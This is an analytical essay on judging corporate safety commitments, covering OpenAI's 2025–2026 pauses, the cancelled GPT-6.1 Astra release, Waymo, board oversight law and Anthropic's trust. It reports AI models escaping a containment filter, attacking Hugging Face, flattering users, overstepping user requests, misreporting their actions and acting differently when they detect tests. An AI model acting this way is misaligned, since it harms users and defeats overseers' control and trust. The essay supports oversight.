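On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulses. The company described how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and the testers had not specifically identified it. The company considered holding the update back because of the testers' unease alone, but released it. It later called this the wrong decision.

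Like the engineers at Thiokol, the testers had a professional judgment that they could not support with convincing numbers. But they expressed it much more mildly, saying that the model felt off, which is much weaker than recommending a delay. OpenAI's account uses "we" for whoever made the decision, so outsiders cannot tell how senior that person was or whether anyone argued for waiting.

OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. This quick withdrawal is only modest evidence that safety took priority, because users had already complained publicly and going back to an existing model was easy.

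OpenAI also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was a matter of judgment and the user data looked good. Outsiders can check whether it keeps this promise.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters on tasks that involved executing code or using tools that could reach the internet. It gradually resumed these tasks under stricter controls. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements.

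On 18 August, the company disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold while it tested safeguards on smaller runs.

OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays", but gave no dollar figure. It estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company would not pass this expense on to customers. If OpenAI keeps the monitoring running, it may be better evidence than the two-week pause, because a company indifferent to safety would be tempted to cut it once public attention faded.

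The August measures look less impressive because outside pressure may have prompted them. The attack on Hugging Face was already public, although the finding about Astra came from OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI launched Astra in September, only weeks after pausing some of the work on it. The new safeguards may have solved the problem quickly, or the pause may have done little to delay the launch.

According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic responded that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Axios also noted that neither company was stopping altogether.

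The next pause came after OpenAI failed to stop its own system promptly. On 20 September, a research model in training found a gap in the filter that was supposed to keep it offline, and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

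The 30-minute rule was about a month old. Either the alert was not considered serious enough for the rule to apply, or the staff missed the deadline by about two hours. A right to stop something is of little use without a working switch and someone who knows when to use it. OpenAI later built a system called Control Room that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. If Control Room becomes unavailable, OpenAI's most advanced research models also stop, so their runs no longer continue when the switch fails.

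OpenAI extended the stop to all training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's two conditions for resuming. The company had to confirm that it had closed the gap and finish further red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards). These conditions are better than a fixed date, but OpenAI itself judged whether it had met them. It ended the pause on 1 October.

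OpenAI did not resume training the model that had escaped. It planned a new run with improvements to the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Abandoning a run wastes the computing power already used on it, so this decision probably cost more than waiting would have.

It is hard to tell how much outside pressure influenced OpenAI's pause in training. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company announced the pause hours after disclosing on 25 September that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Lawmakers and experts were calling for a slowdown. But OpenAI's own monitors had caught the escape five days earlier, and the federal government wasn't demanding a halt. President Trump told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

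It is unclear when the wider pause began, so it may have lasted from about 6 to 11 days. OpenAI later dated the pause from 20 September, but wrote in its incident report that it stopped the affected run first and "subsequently decided" to pause everything else.

A shortage of computing power could also make a pause more attractive, because pausing training can free computing power for paying customers. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed a coordinated slowdown with staff. At the same time, demand for Astra had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. But a shortage doesn't explain why OpenAI paused after a specific escape and set conditions related to it.

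### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal had reported the cancellation earlier that day. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them.

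Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, identifies the two evaluations on which the model did worse than its predecessor. One measured whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do, and the other whether it reported its actions accurately. The objectors' reasons match OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o update to treat deception as grounds for blocking a launch. The harder half of that promise, blocking a launch when objectors have only a feeling that something is off, remains untested because this time they had test scores.

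The cancellation had a commercial cost. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic.

Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) noted that news of the cancellation came one day before DevDay, OpenAI's annual developer conference. Losing a new model just before its main showcase was awkward for the company, which makes the decision more credible. A sceptic could reply that the timing also guaranteed attention.

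OpenAI gave up less than "cancelled" suggests, because it intended to keep using the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, produces the base model, and further training shapes how it behaves. OpenAI therefore kept a large part of its investment, and by mid-November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. To apply the last of the five tests, an outsider would compare the new model's results on the two failed evaluations with those of GPT-6.1.

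OpenAI also kept selling GPT-6 Astra. On the day the cancellation became public, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. Still, the contrast with the cancellation fits Aghion and Tirole's point that a boss tolerates more from a project already under way than from one she has yet to approve.

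Jain explained why the decision was made but not who made it. It is plausible that her team objected and the product team gave way, but outsiders would need a record of the decision to confirm that.

### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic saw no need for a pause in August, but on 30 November 2026 it announced one of its own. Dario Amodei wrote in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

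Anthropic's delay is less easily explained by outside pressure than OpenAI's pauses, because Anthropic was not responding to a particular failure. It still faced some pressure, since Amodei had publicly called for slower development and would have looked inconsistent if his own company had continued at full speed. Smaller-scale research continued, so the company gave up less, and Anthropic itself decides when to resume.

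Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models how AI may develop, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5–7% of six weeks.

This estimate doesn't show that the delay was insincere. A company can give up six weeks of its lead and barely change when dangerous systems appear, particularly if it catches up later or its rivals keep going. What Anthropic gave up by delaying is evidence about its priorities, even if the delay helped everyone else by only the estimated 2 to 3 days.

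### Waymo and the Austin school buses

A company's response when outsiders ask it to stop can reveal as much as a pause it chooses for itself. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 cases of Waymo's robotaxis illegally passing school buses that had stopped with their warning signals on, including one in which a student was still in the road. The district said five of the violations happened after Waymo had told it about software changes meant to fix the problem.

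On 20 November, the district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools during the hours when buses were picking up and dropping off children, until the company could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. Waymo declined and relied on software updates instead. In December it recalled more than 3,000 vehicles, but the recall was a formal record of a software fix, and the cars stayed on the road.

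Waymo defended itself by citing its overall record. Mauricio Peña, its chief safety officer, said its cars had twelve times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did, but acknowledged that they should behave better around buses. No child had been hurt. If human drivers had replaced the robotaxis during school hours, the total risk to pedestrians could have risen.

That argument is reasonable for a decision about the whole fleet, but less so for the narrow pause the district requested. As at Cruise, a good overall record is a poor guide to a specific fault, which every car with the same software shares. The district's proposal would have required Waymo to demonstrate a fix before returning to those streets. Instead, the cars kept driving while the district collected evidence that the fix hadn't worked.

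The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had already opened an inquiry in October, after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta, and in December it asked the company for information about Austin. The National Transportation Safety Board began its own investigation in January 2026, after violations continued despite the recall. Its preliminary report described a case in which a car stopped and prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no and the car drove past, which software updates to the car alone might not have prevented.

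On the five tests, the recall is weak evidence that safety took priority, because it came after a public dispute and a federal inquiry, and Waymo lost little driving time. The refusal is stronger evidence that safety did not take priority, since the district had asked for only a few hours a day in a few places. But it does not show that Waymo ignores safety in general, or whether anyone inside the company had argued for accepting the request.

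### Whether voluntary stops show real priority

People who credit companies for these stops emphasise what the companies gave up. Jackson thought the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra suggested that OpenAI took its duty to limit harm seriously. He expected some people to dismiss it as a way of making the product sound powerful, and accepted that dramatic talk from AI executives had helped create that impression. But he pointed out that many people in the field sincerely believe in the dangers, and that investors had been reacting badly to talk about safety problems. If safety scares lower a company's value, announcing one to promote a product would be expensive.

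Others considered the decision the least a company should do. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, compared it to a carmaker holding back a vehicle whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison makes the stop weaker evidence that the company puts safety first, because even a carmaker that cared only about lawsuits and its reputation would hold back such a car. Baronchelli also noted that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm, so outsiders cannot tell whether the decision was close.

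Close decisions would be more informative. If GPT-6.1 Astra was so deceptive that customers would have abandoned it, the product team might have wanted to hold it back too. If it was only slightly worse than its predecessor and customers would have loved it, the safety staff must have had considerable influence. Publishing the two scores and the threshold would help outsiders tell which was the case.

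Jackson mainly objected that OpenAI should not be the one deciding. He argued that companies profit from having the best model on the market, and that a competitor may exploit the delay even if OpenAI behaves sensibly. He wanted governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, welcomed the decision but also wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how companies make such choices.

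Jackson's proposal would give a regulator the right to refuse approval for a product, while the company kept its own right to hold the product back. Aircraft makers already work this way. This answers a reader who replied under Jackson's article that only OpenAI could decide not to release something it had created.

He could make this objection and still think OpenAI was sincere. A voluntary stop is evidence about the people running the company at the time, and those people can leave, change their minds or face a stronger competitor next time. The evidence lasts longer if the company turns the stop into a rule that someone else can enforce.

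### What an unused veto shows

Many companies have a safety veto that, as far as outsiders know, nobody has ever used. How much outsiders can learn from that depends on how often a working veto would have blocked a launch.

Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that a veto is live, meaning that its holder can really use it, or dead. A live veto would block 10% of launches, and a dead one would never block any. These rates and the ones below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. If each launch is independent, the probability that a live veto blocks none of 12 launches is

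0.9¹² ≈ 0.28.

A veto with no force would certainly produce the same record, so the probability that the veto has force falls from 50% to 0.28 / (0.28 + 1), or about 22%.

If a working veto would block only 2% of launches, the probability of 12 launches without a block is 0.98¹², or about 0.78. The outsider's estimate of the probability that the veto works then falls only to about 44%, so the outsider has learned very little.

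The refusal rate to assume is low if product teams hold back launches they expect the safety staff to refuse. It should be higher at a company that launches often, tests late and works on dangerous products. An outsider who doesn't know these things about a company should try several rates and see whether the conclusion changes.

A single blocked launch doesn't prove that the veto works either, because a company with an ineffective veto might still cancel a launch for commercial reasons and present it as a safety decision. If that happened in 1% of launches, the probability of exactly one apparent block in 12 launches would be about 0.11, compared with 0.38 for a working veto that blocks 10%. Seeing one block would therefore raise the estimated probability that the veto works from 50% to about 78%. The five tests help an outsider decide whether a particular block was likely commercial.

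Companies could make these estimates much more precise by publishing how many launches their safety reviewers had considered, delayed, approved with conditions or refused. They could do this without describing the products. Few outsiders can get such figures by asking. In November 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reported that Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential.

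Kolter's refusal to answer is not evidence either way if he would have refused whether the committee had blocked five launches or none. His description of the committee's power is more useful. O'Brien wrote that the committee could halt releases, while Kolter said it could "request delays" until the company had taken certain precautions. Such a request is only a recommendation unless the company has to comply.

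## Judging whether the board oversees safety

When a chief executive overrules a safety officer, the board of directors is usually the only body inside the company that can change the decision. But directors meet only a few times a year, and most of what they know comes from the executives they supervise. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, have ruled on what a board must do about this, and outsiders can use those rulings as a list of things to look for.

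### What Delaware courts look for

Directors of a Delaware company have a duty of oversight, often called the Caremark duty after a 1996 case. If they breach it, shareholders can sue them on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. The duty is easy to meet because directors breach it only through bad faith, either by making no real attempt to set up a system that informs them of the company's main risks, or by setting one up and then knowingly ignoring it.

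The best-known modern case is *Marchand v. Barnhill*. After a 2015 listeria outbreak at the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries killed three people, a shareholder used the company's board minutes to argue that the directors had never tried to monitor food safety. A lower court dismissed the claim, but the Delaware Supreme Court revived it in an opinion by Strine (2019).

Blue Bell's board minutes were damaging because they left out evidence of listeria. On 20 and 24 January 2014, an outside laboratory reported signs of the bacteria at the company's Oklahoma plant. The minutes of the board's 29 January meeting don't mention the results. The company received ten positive tests that year, but the directors heard only good news, including that an outside sanitation audit "went well". On 13 February 2015, Blue Bell learned that Texas health officials had found listeria in its samples. The board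 met six days later and didn't discuss the finding.

Strine noted that the board had no committee responsible for food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule requiring managers to send the directors safety reports. The directors replied that Blue Bell had safety manuals, commissioned audits and underwent government inspections. Strine answered that this showed only that managers were following some of the rules, not that the board was monitoring them. The directors also said that managers regularly briefed them on operations, but almost every board gets such briefings.

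The court had to assume at this stage that the shareholder's factual claims were true, so it decided only that the case could continue.

Two years later, Delaware judge Morgan Zurn applied the same reasoning to Boeing, whose 737 MAX had crashed twice, killing 346 people. On 7 September 2021, she let shareholders pursue their claim against the directors. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the audit committee dealt mainly with financial risks. Safety was not a regular item on the board's agenda, and employees and managers had no set way to warn the directors. After the first crash, in October 2018, the board waited more than three weeks to hold a call about it, and attendance was optional.

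Boeing had thousands of engineers working on safety at the time, and the ruling was about whether what they knew reached the board.

The two sides settled in November 2021 for $237.5 million. According to HeraldNet, the directors' insurers would pay the money to Boeing, minus fees and expenses, and no director would pay anything. NDTV (2021) reported that Boeing did not have to admit negligence. Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* and Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a page by the shareholders' lawyers, describe the other main terms:

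- Boeing would add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety within a year, and have at least three such directors.
- Its bylaws would require the chair of the board to be an independent director.
- For five years, an ombudsperson would hear employees' safety concerns, including any about interference with the staff who approve aircraft on the regulator's behalf.

The ombudsperson would report to the chief aerospace safety officer, who is a manager, so an employee's complaint could still pass through management before it reached a director. Turnover on the board may have mattered more than the payment. Eight of the 13 directors serving at the time of the crashes were due to leave by January 2022.

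When a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX in January 2024, Boeing already had these changes in place, along with a board committee on aerospace safety created in 2019. A board can meet the legal standard and still fail to prevent accidents, because the courts ask whether directors tried to set up an oversight system, not whether it worked well. Strine noted that lawsuits over board oversight usually fail if the company can show it had a relevant committee, regular reports or an outside auditor. Delaware courts had dismissed such a lawsuit against General Motors' directors even though the company's conduct had led to customers' deaths.

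An outsider learns more from the absence of a board safety committee than from its presence. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of companies whose boards take safety seriously have such a committee, and so do 60% of other companies. Finding a committee then multiplies the odds that the board is serious by only about 1.6 (0.95 / 0.60), while finding none divides them by eight (0.05 / 0.40).

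### A checklist for outsiders

The questions below start with the gaps at Blue Bell and Boeing. The last two are about what directors would do once they had the information.

| Question | A good sign | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| Is a committee responsible for safety? | Its charter covers the safety of the product, not just "risk" | Committee charters, annual filings to shareholders |
| Does the board discuss safety regularly? | A fixed schedule, or a briefing before every major launch | Charters, and minutes that emerge in lawsuits |
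| Must managers report safety problems to the board? | A rule specifies which problems and how quickly | Company policies, agreements with regulators |
| Can warnings bypass the chief executive? | Safety staff and outside auditors meet directors without executives present | Charters, sworn testimony |
| Does bad news arrive? | Minutes record unwelcome test results | Court exhibits, investigation reports |
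| Could the directors oppose the chief executive? | They don't owe the chief executive their careers or fortunes | Directors' biographies, disclosures of business ties |
| What can the directors decide? | They have an explicit right to delay or stop something | Charters, certificates of incorporation, agreements with regulators |

Board minutes are the best evidence on several of these questions, but few outsiders can get them. Delaware law lets shareholders demand certain company records if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating wrongdoing. A 2025 amendment mostly limits shareholders to formal documents, such as minutes and presentations to the board. People who don't own shares usually have to wait until a lawsuit makes the documents public.

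Board minutes have also become easier to misread. In *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021), a corporate law firm reminded directors to document their oversight in a form they could later give to shareholders. Careful boards will follow this advice, but so will boards that mainly want to avoid being sued, so a line saying "the board discussed safety" is weaker evidence than it would have been in 2014. Entries showing that directors rejected a manager's explanation, or asked for a test and later received the result, are harder to produce for show.

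A company's description of a director as "independent" isn't enough to show that the director could oppose the chief executive. One of Blue Bell's directors, W.J. Rankin, had worked there for 28 years and owed his rise to the chief executive's family, which had also led a campaign to name a college building after him. He had once voted against the chief executive on a corporate governance question, and the lower court treated this as a sign of independence. Strine disagreed, because suing someone is a much more serious step than voting against him. An outsider should ask whether a director could take the most hostile step that safety might require, which could mean dismissing the chief executive.

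### What OpenAI's directors knew before November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the company that built and sold its models. The directors had a strong legal position, but they depended on Sam Altman, the chief executive, for information. Much of the evidence about what he told them became public in spring 2026, when a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competitor, went to trial.

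Several witnesses said OpenAI's board didn't hear about important events. Helen Toner, a former director, testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. Shivon Zilis, another former director, also testified that OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling the board first (California Insider, 2026). Zilis is close to Musk, but her account matches Toner's.

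A board with a set rule about which launches it must hear of would not have depended on an executive's guess about which ones would matter. That holds even if, as OpenAI could argue, ChatGPT looked like a minor release at the time because the company was already selling access to similar models.

The dispute about safety approvals concerns OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, an internal group that reviewed models before release and, despite its name, was not part of the board of directors. The evidence covers three separate claims.

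First, Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the group had reviewed it, according to testimony from Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she did not consider the model very dangerous, but thought OpenAI needed to establish reliable habits before its technology became more powerful. The journalist Keach Hagey reported in 2025 that a director learned of the missed review from an employee in a hallway, just after a long board meeting at which Altman hadn't mentioned it.

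The second claim is that Altman gave a colleague false information about a review. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, said in a sworn deposition that he had told her OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go to the Deployment Safety Board. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that, when asked whether he was telling the truth, she said he wasn't. AI Directory reports that she sent the model through the review anyway. Altman made this statement to Murati, so it doesn't establish what he told the directors.

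Musk's lawyer went further, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. According to Piedmont Exedra, the lawyer told an expert witness on nonprofit governance that he expected to prove this, and the witness replied that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. The witness, whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, was responding to a hypothetical. If Murati was talking about the same model, her testimony contradicts the lawyer's claim.

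The third claim, that Altman misled the directors themselves about safety approvals, is supported by less public sworn evidence. Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. In one example Hagey described, Altman told the directors that the safety group had approved three new GPT-4 features, but Toner asked for the documents and found that it had approved only one. At the trial, former director Tasha McCauley testified more generally that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

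There is evidence on the other side. After Altman's return, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review his dismissal. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety, and that his conduct did not require his removal. However, OpenAI commissioned the review and did not publish the full report. The trial testimony has its own bias, since Musk's lawyers used it to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

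The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI in May 2026, and KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that Musk planned to appeal. The verdict did not establish what Altman told the directors, because the lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission.

Without deciding who was honest, an outsider can conclude that the board lacked a reliable way to find out about launches and missed reviews, because the directors often learned of them by accident. That is a serious gap by Delaware's standards, whatever caused it.

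### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In autumn 2023 the directors began to get information from other executives. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a fellow director, testified that the independent directors had asked him to collect screenshots supporting his concerns about Altman (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). His 52-page memo relied heavily on material from Murati. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the directors were more likely to know the facts once they had a source other than the chief executive.

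On 16 November, four of the six directors signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. They announced it the next day, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nobody seriously disputed their right to do it.

The board could not make Altman's firing last. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reconstructs the following days from trial exhibits. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire all of OpenAI's staff to work under Altman. More than 750 employees, almost the whole company, signed a letter threatening to accept. Murati signed first, and Sutskever signed too. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and Toner and McCauley were leaving the board.

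OpenAI's employees had a financial reason to want Sam Altman back. When the board dismissed him, the company was arranging for them to sell some of their shares, and the deal might have collapsed without him. Many probably also thought he was a good chief executive, or resented a decision that nobody had explained to them.

The case shows a limit of Aghion and Tirole's model, in which a boss who knows the facts gets what she wants because her subordinates can't leave. OpenAI's directors had formal authority and had finally gathered information, but the company also depended on its staff and on a partner for money and computing power. Both the staff and the partner could refuse to go along with the directors.

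Better preparation might have helped the board. According to AIChief's summary of the criticism at the trial, the board had not heard Altman's side, looked at his personnel records or consulted Microsoft, other investors or customers. Toner blamed Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence but didn't tell her team that she had. Field reports that Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". But consulting more people beforehand would have given Altman and Microsoft time to organise against the decision.

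The dismissal was also a very large step. Directors who can only keep or replace the chief executive have no suitable response to an ordinary disagreement about a launch. A right to postpone one release is more limited but easier to use, because hundreds of people are unlikely to resign over a delay of a few weeks. OpenAI's later reforms moved toward giving directors this right.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

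OpenAI (2024) announced a Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, led by four directors: Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. Five senior employees also joined, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of the company's safety processes. Altman therefore helped oversee his own decisions, alongside several people who worked for him.

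That arrangement lasted less than four months. On 16 September, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would become an independent part of the board. Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. Company leaders would brief the committee before major releases. It would also have regular contact with the safety and security teams, who might mention problems that the briefings left out.

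The September announcement left open whether the committee could delay a release on its own. It promised that the committee would approve a new, integrated safety framework. But under the Preparedness Framework of the following April, leadership decides on changes to the framework, so the committee may have a smaller part in writing the rules than the announcement suggested.

Delaware's attorney general published the clearest statement of the committee's powers. In October 2025, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose its plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. Under the published terms, the committee belongs to the nonprofit and can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds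 would allow the release.

| Action | Can the committee do it alone? |
|---|---|
| Review safety practices in development and release | Yes |
| Require safeguards before a release, or halt it | Yes, under the October 2025 terms |
| Attend meetings of the for-profit board | Only its chair, who can observe but not vote |
| Halt training or use by OpenAI's own staff | Unclear, because the terms mention only halting releases |
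| Choose or remove for-profit directors | No, the nonprofit board does this |
| Dismiss the chief executive | No |
| Choose its own members | No, the nonprofit board does this |

On paper, the agreements let the committee veto releases, although Kolter, its chair, described this more mildly as a power to request delays. If he thinks of it that way, he may use it less than the agreements allow. He also told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

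The gap about training and internal use matters because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an internal test. A power limited to releases would not have prevented the attack. The committee might argue that its right to require safeguards also covers such tests, but the public doesn't know whether it has ever tried to use that right on one.

The committee's independence has limits too. In November 2025, its three other members also sat on the for-profit board, and Altman remained a director of the nonprofit that appoints the committee. The terms partly address this by requiring the for-profit directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety questions. The attorneys general can also object if OpenAI breaks its commitments, so this veto is better protected than one that exists only in company policy.

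The committee's main weakness is still a lack of information, as it was for the board in 2023. Its four part-time directors cannot test a model themselves. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode and one of OpenAI's sharpest critics, told O'Brien he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire its own staff. He thought the commitments could matter a great deal or turn out to be "just the words on paper".

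Paul Christiano, who joined the committee in September 2026, added to its expertise. He helped develop the method of training AI models from human feedback and is one of the best-known researchers on keeping AI under human control. He can probably recognise a weak safety evaluation without help from OpenAI's managers. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) estimated a 4% risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI within a year and 15% within three years, and said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

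Christiano's appointment is modest evidence in OpenAI's favour. A company that wanted a quiet committee would avoid a director with his reputation and views, because his resignation in protest would make headlines. But OpenAI was also under heavy criticism over the Hugging Face attack, and appointing a respected critic is an easy way to respond to it. Christiano wrote that joining was not an endorsement, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

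### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside oversight body that the company described publicly in September 2023, holds a special class of shares whose main right is to elect and remove some of the company's directors. The trustees own no stake in Anthropic, so they don't profit if it grows faster.

Anthropic chose the first five trustees, who came from policy research, global health charities and AI safety. One of them, Christiano, left in 2024 to work for the US government. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so the company's shareholders have no vote on later trustees.

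The Trust's right to appoint directors grew in stages, from one of five seats to a majority. The Trust was slow to use this right, appointing its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024 and its second, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, a year later. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that directors chosen by the Trust had become a majority with the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

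The Trust has few direct rights over safety decisions. Anthropic's safety policy requires the Trust's approval for outside reviewers and, in the special case of marginal risk, for a Risk Report. The policy gives the Trust no general right to block a release or a change to the policy.

Changes to the Trust normally need the trustees' agreement, but a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust and its powers without it. Anthropic explained in 2023 that the required share would rise as the Trust gained power, but it did not give the figures. Outsiders should look for this clause first in any future filing, because the required share could make such a change almost impossible or allow a few large investors to force it through.

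Critics think Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a weak check on the company for several reasons. In 2024 it had appointed only one director and was down to three trustees, none with technical expertise in AI. Its early choices for the board were technology executives with experience of growing companies, not people known for challenging a chief executive over safety. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, are also directors.

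A legal argument adds to these doubts. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told Time magazine in 2024 that even directors chosen by the Trust owe duties to shareholders. Time concluded that they probably could not do anything as drastic as OpenAI's board did when it dismissed its chief executive. If so, the Trust would have little influence, because a board's power depends largely on being able to dismiss the chief executive. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. If the directors had weighed those interests carefully, they could probably defend a costly dismissal in court.

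Defenders of the Trust describe it as a backstop. On this view, the trustees' job is to prevent investors from gradually taking over the board and pushing it to put profits first, not to manage the company or decide on launches. They need to act only if the company's leaders seriously depart from its mission, so one would expect them to rarely intervene if things are going well. The trustees also receive Anthropic's Risk Reports and regular briefings, so they should have some warning.

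The two sides partly disagree about which danger matters most. Trustees who own no shares but control the board are a sensible defence if the main threat is investors pressuring well-meaning executives. But the Trust can do little in time if the executives themselves make a bad decision about one model, because it would have to persuade or replace directors, who would then have to overrule or dismiss Amodei.

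OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive in 2023 but couldn't make the dismissal last. Anthropic's employees also hold valuable shares, and many joined because they trusted its founders. The Trust would be stronger if its directors agreed beforehand on what would justify a dismissal, who would take over, and how they would explain it to the staff. It could also ask for the right to stop a single release without replacing anyone, which OpenAI's committee already has on paper.

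## Checking safety's share of money, time and executive pay

A head of safety with a veto may still find nothing to object to if she has too few staff or too little computing power or time, and outsiders may mistake her silence for approval. How a company divides its resources also shows its priorities, because a chip that is running safety tests can't train the next product at the same time.

An outsider can check a company's claim about resources in four steps:

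1. Find the promise in the company's own words, with its date and deadline.
2. Find the unit. A promise of "20%" could refer to money, staff or chips, and to one year's supply or several.
3. Look for evidence of delivery, such as accounts from the people who were supposed to receive the resources.
4. Compare the amount with what the rest of the company got. If the safety budget doubles while the company's spending quadruples, safety's share has halved. When Uber went from two operators per test car to one, it halved the supervision of each car, however many operators it employed in total.

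### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power

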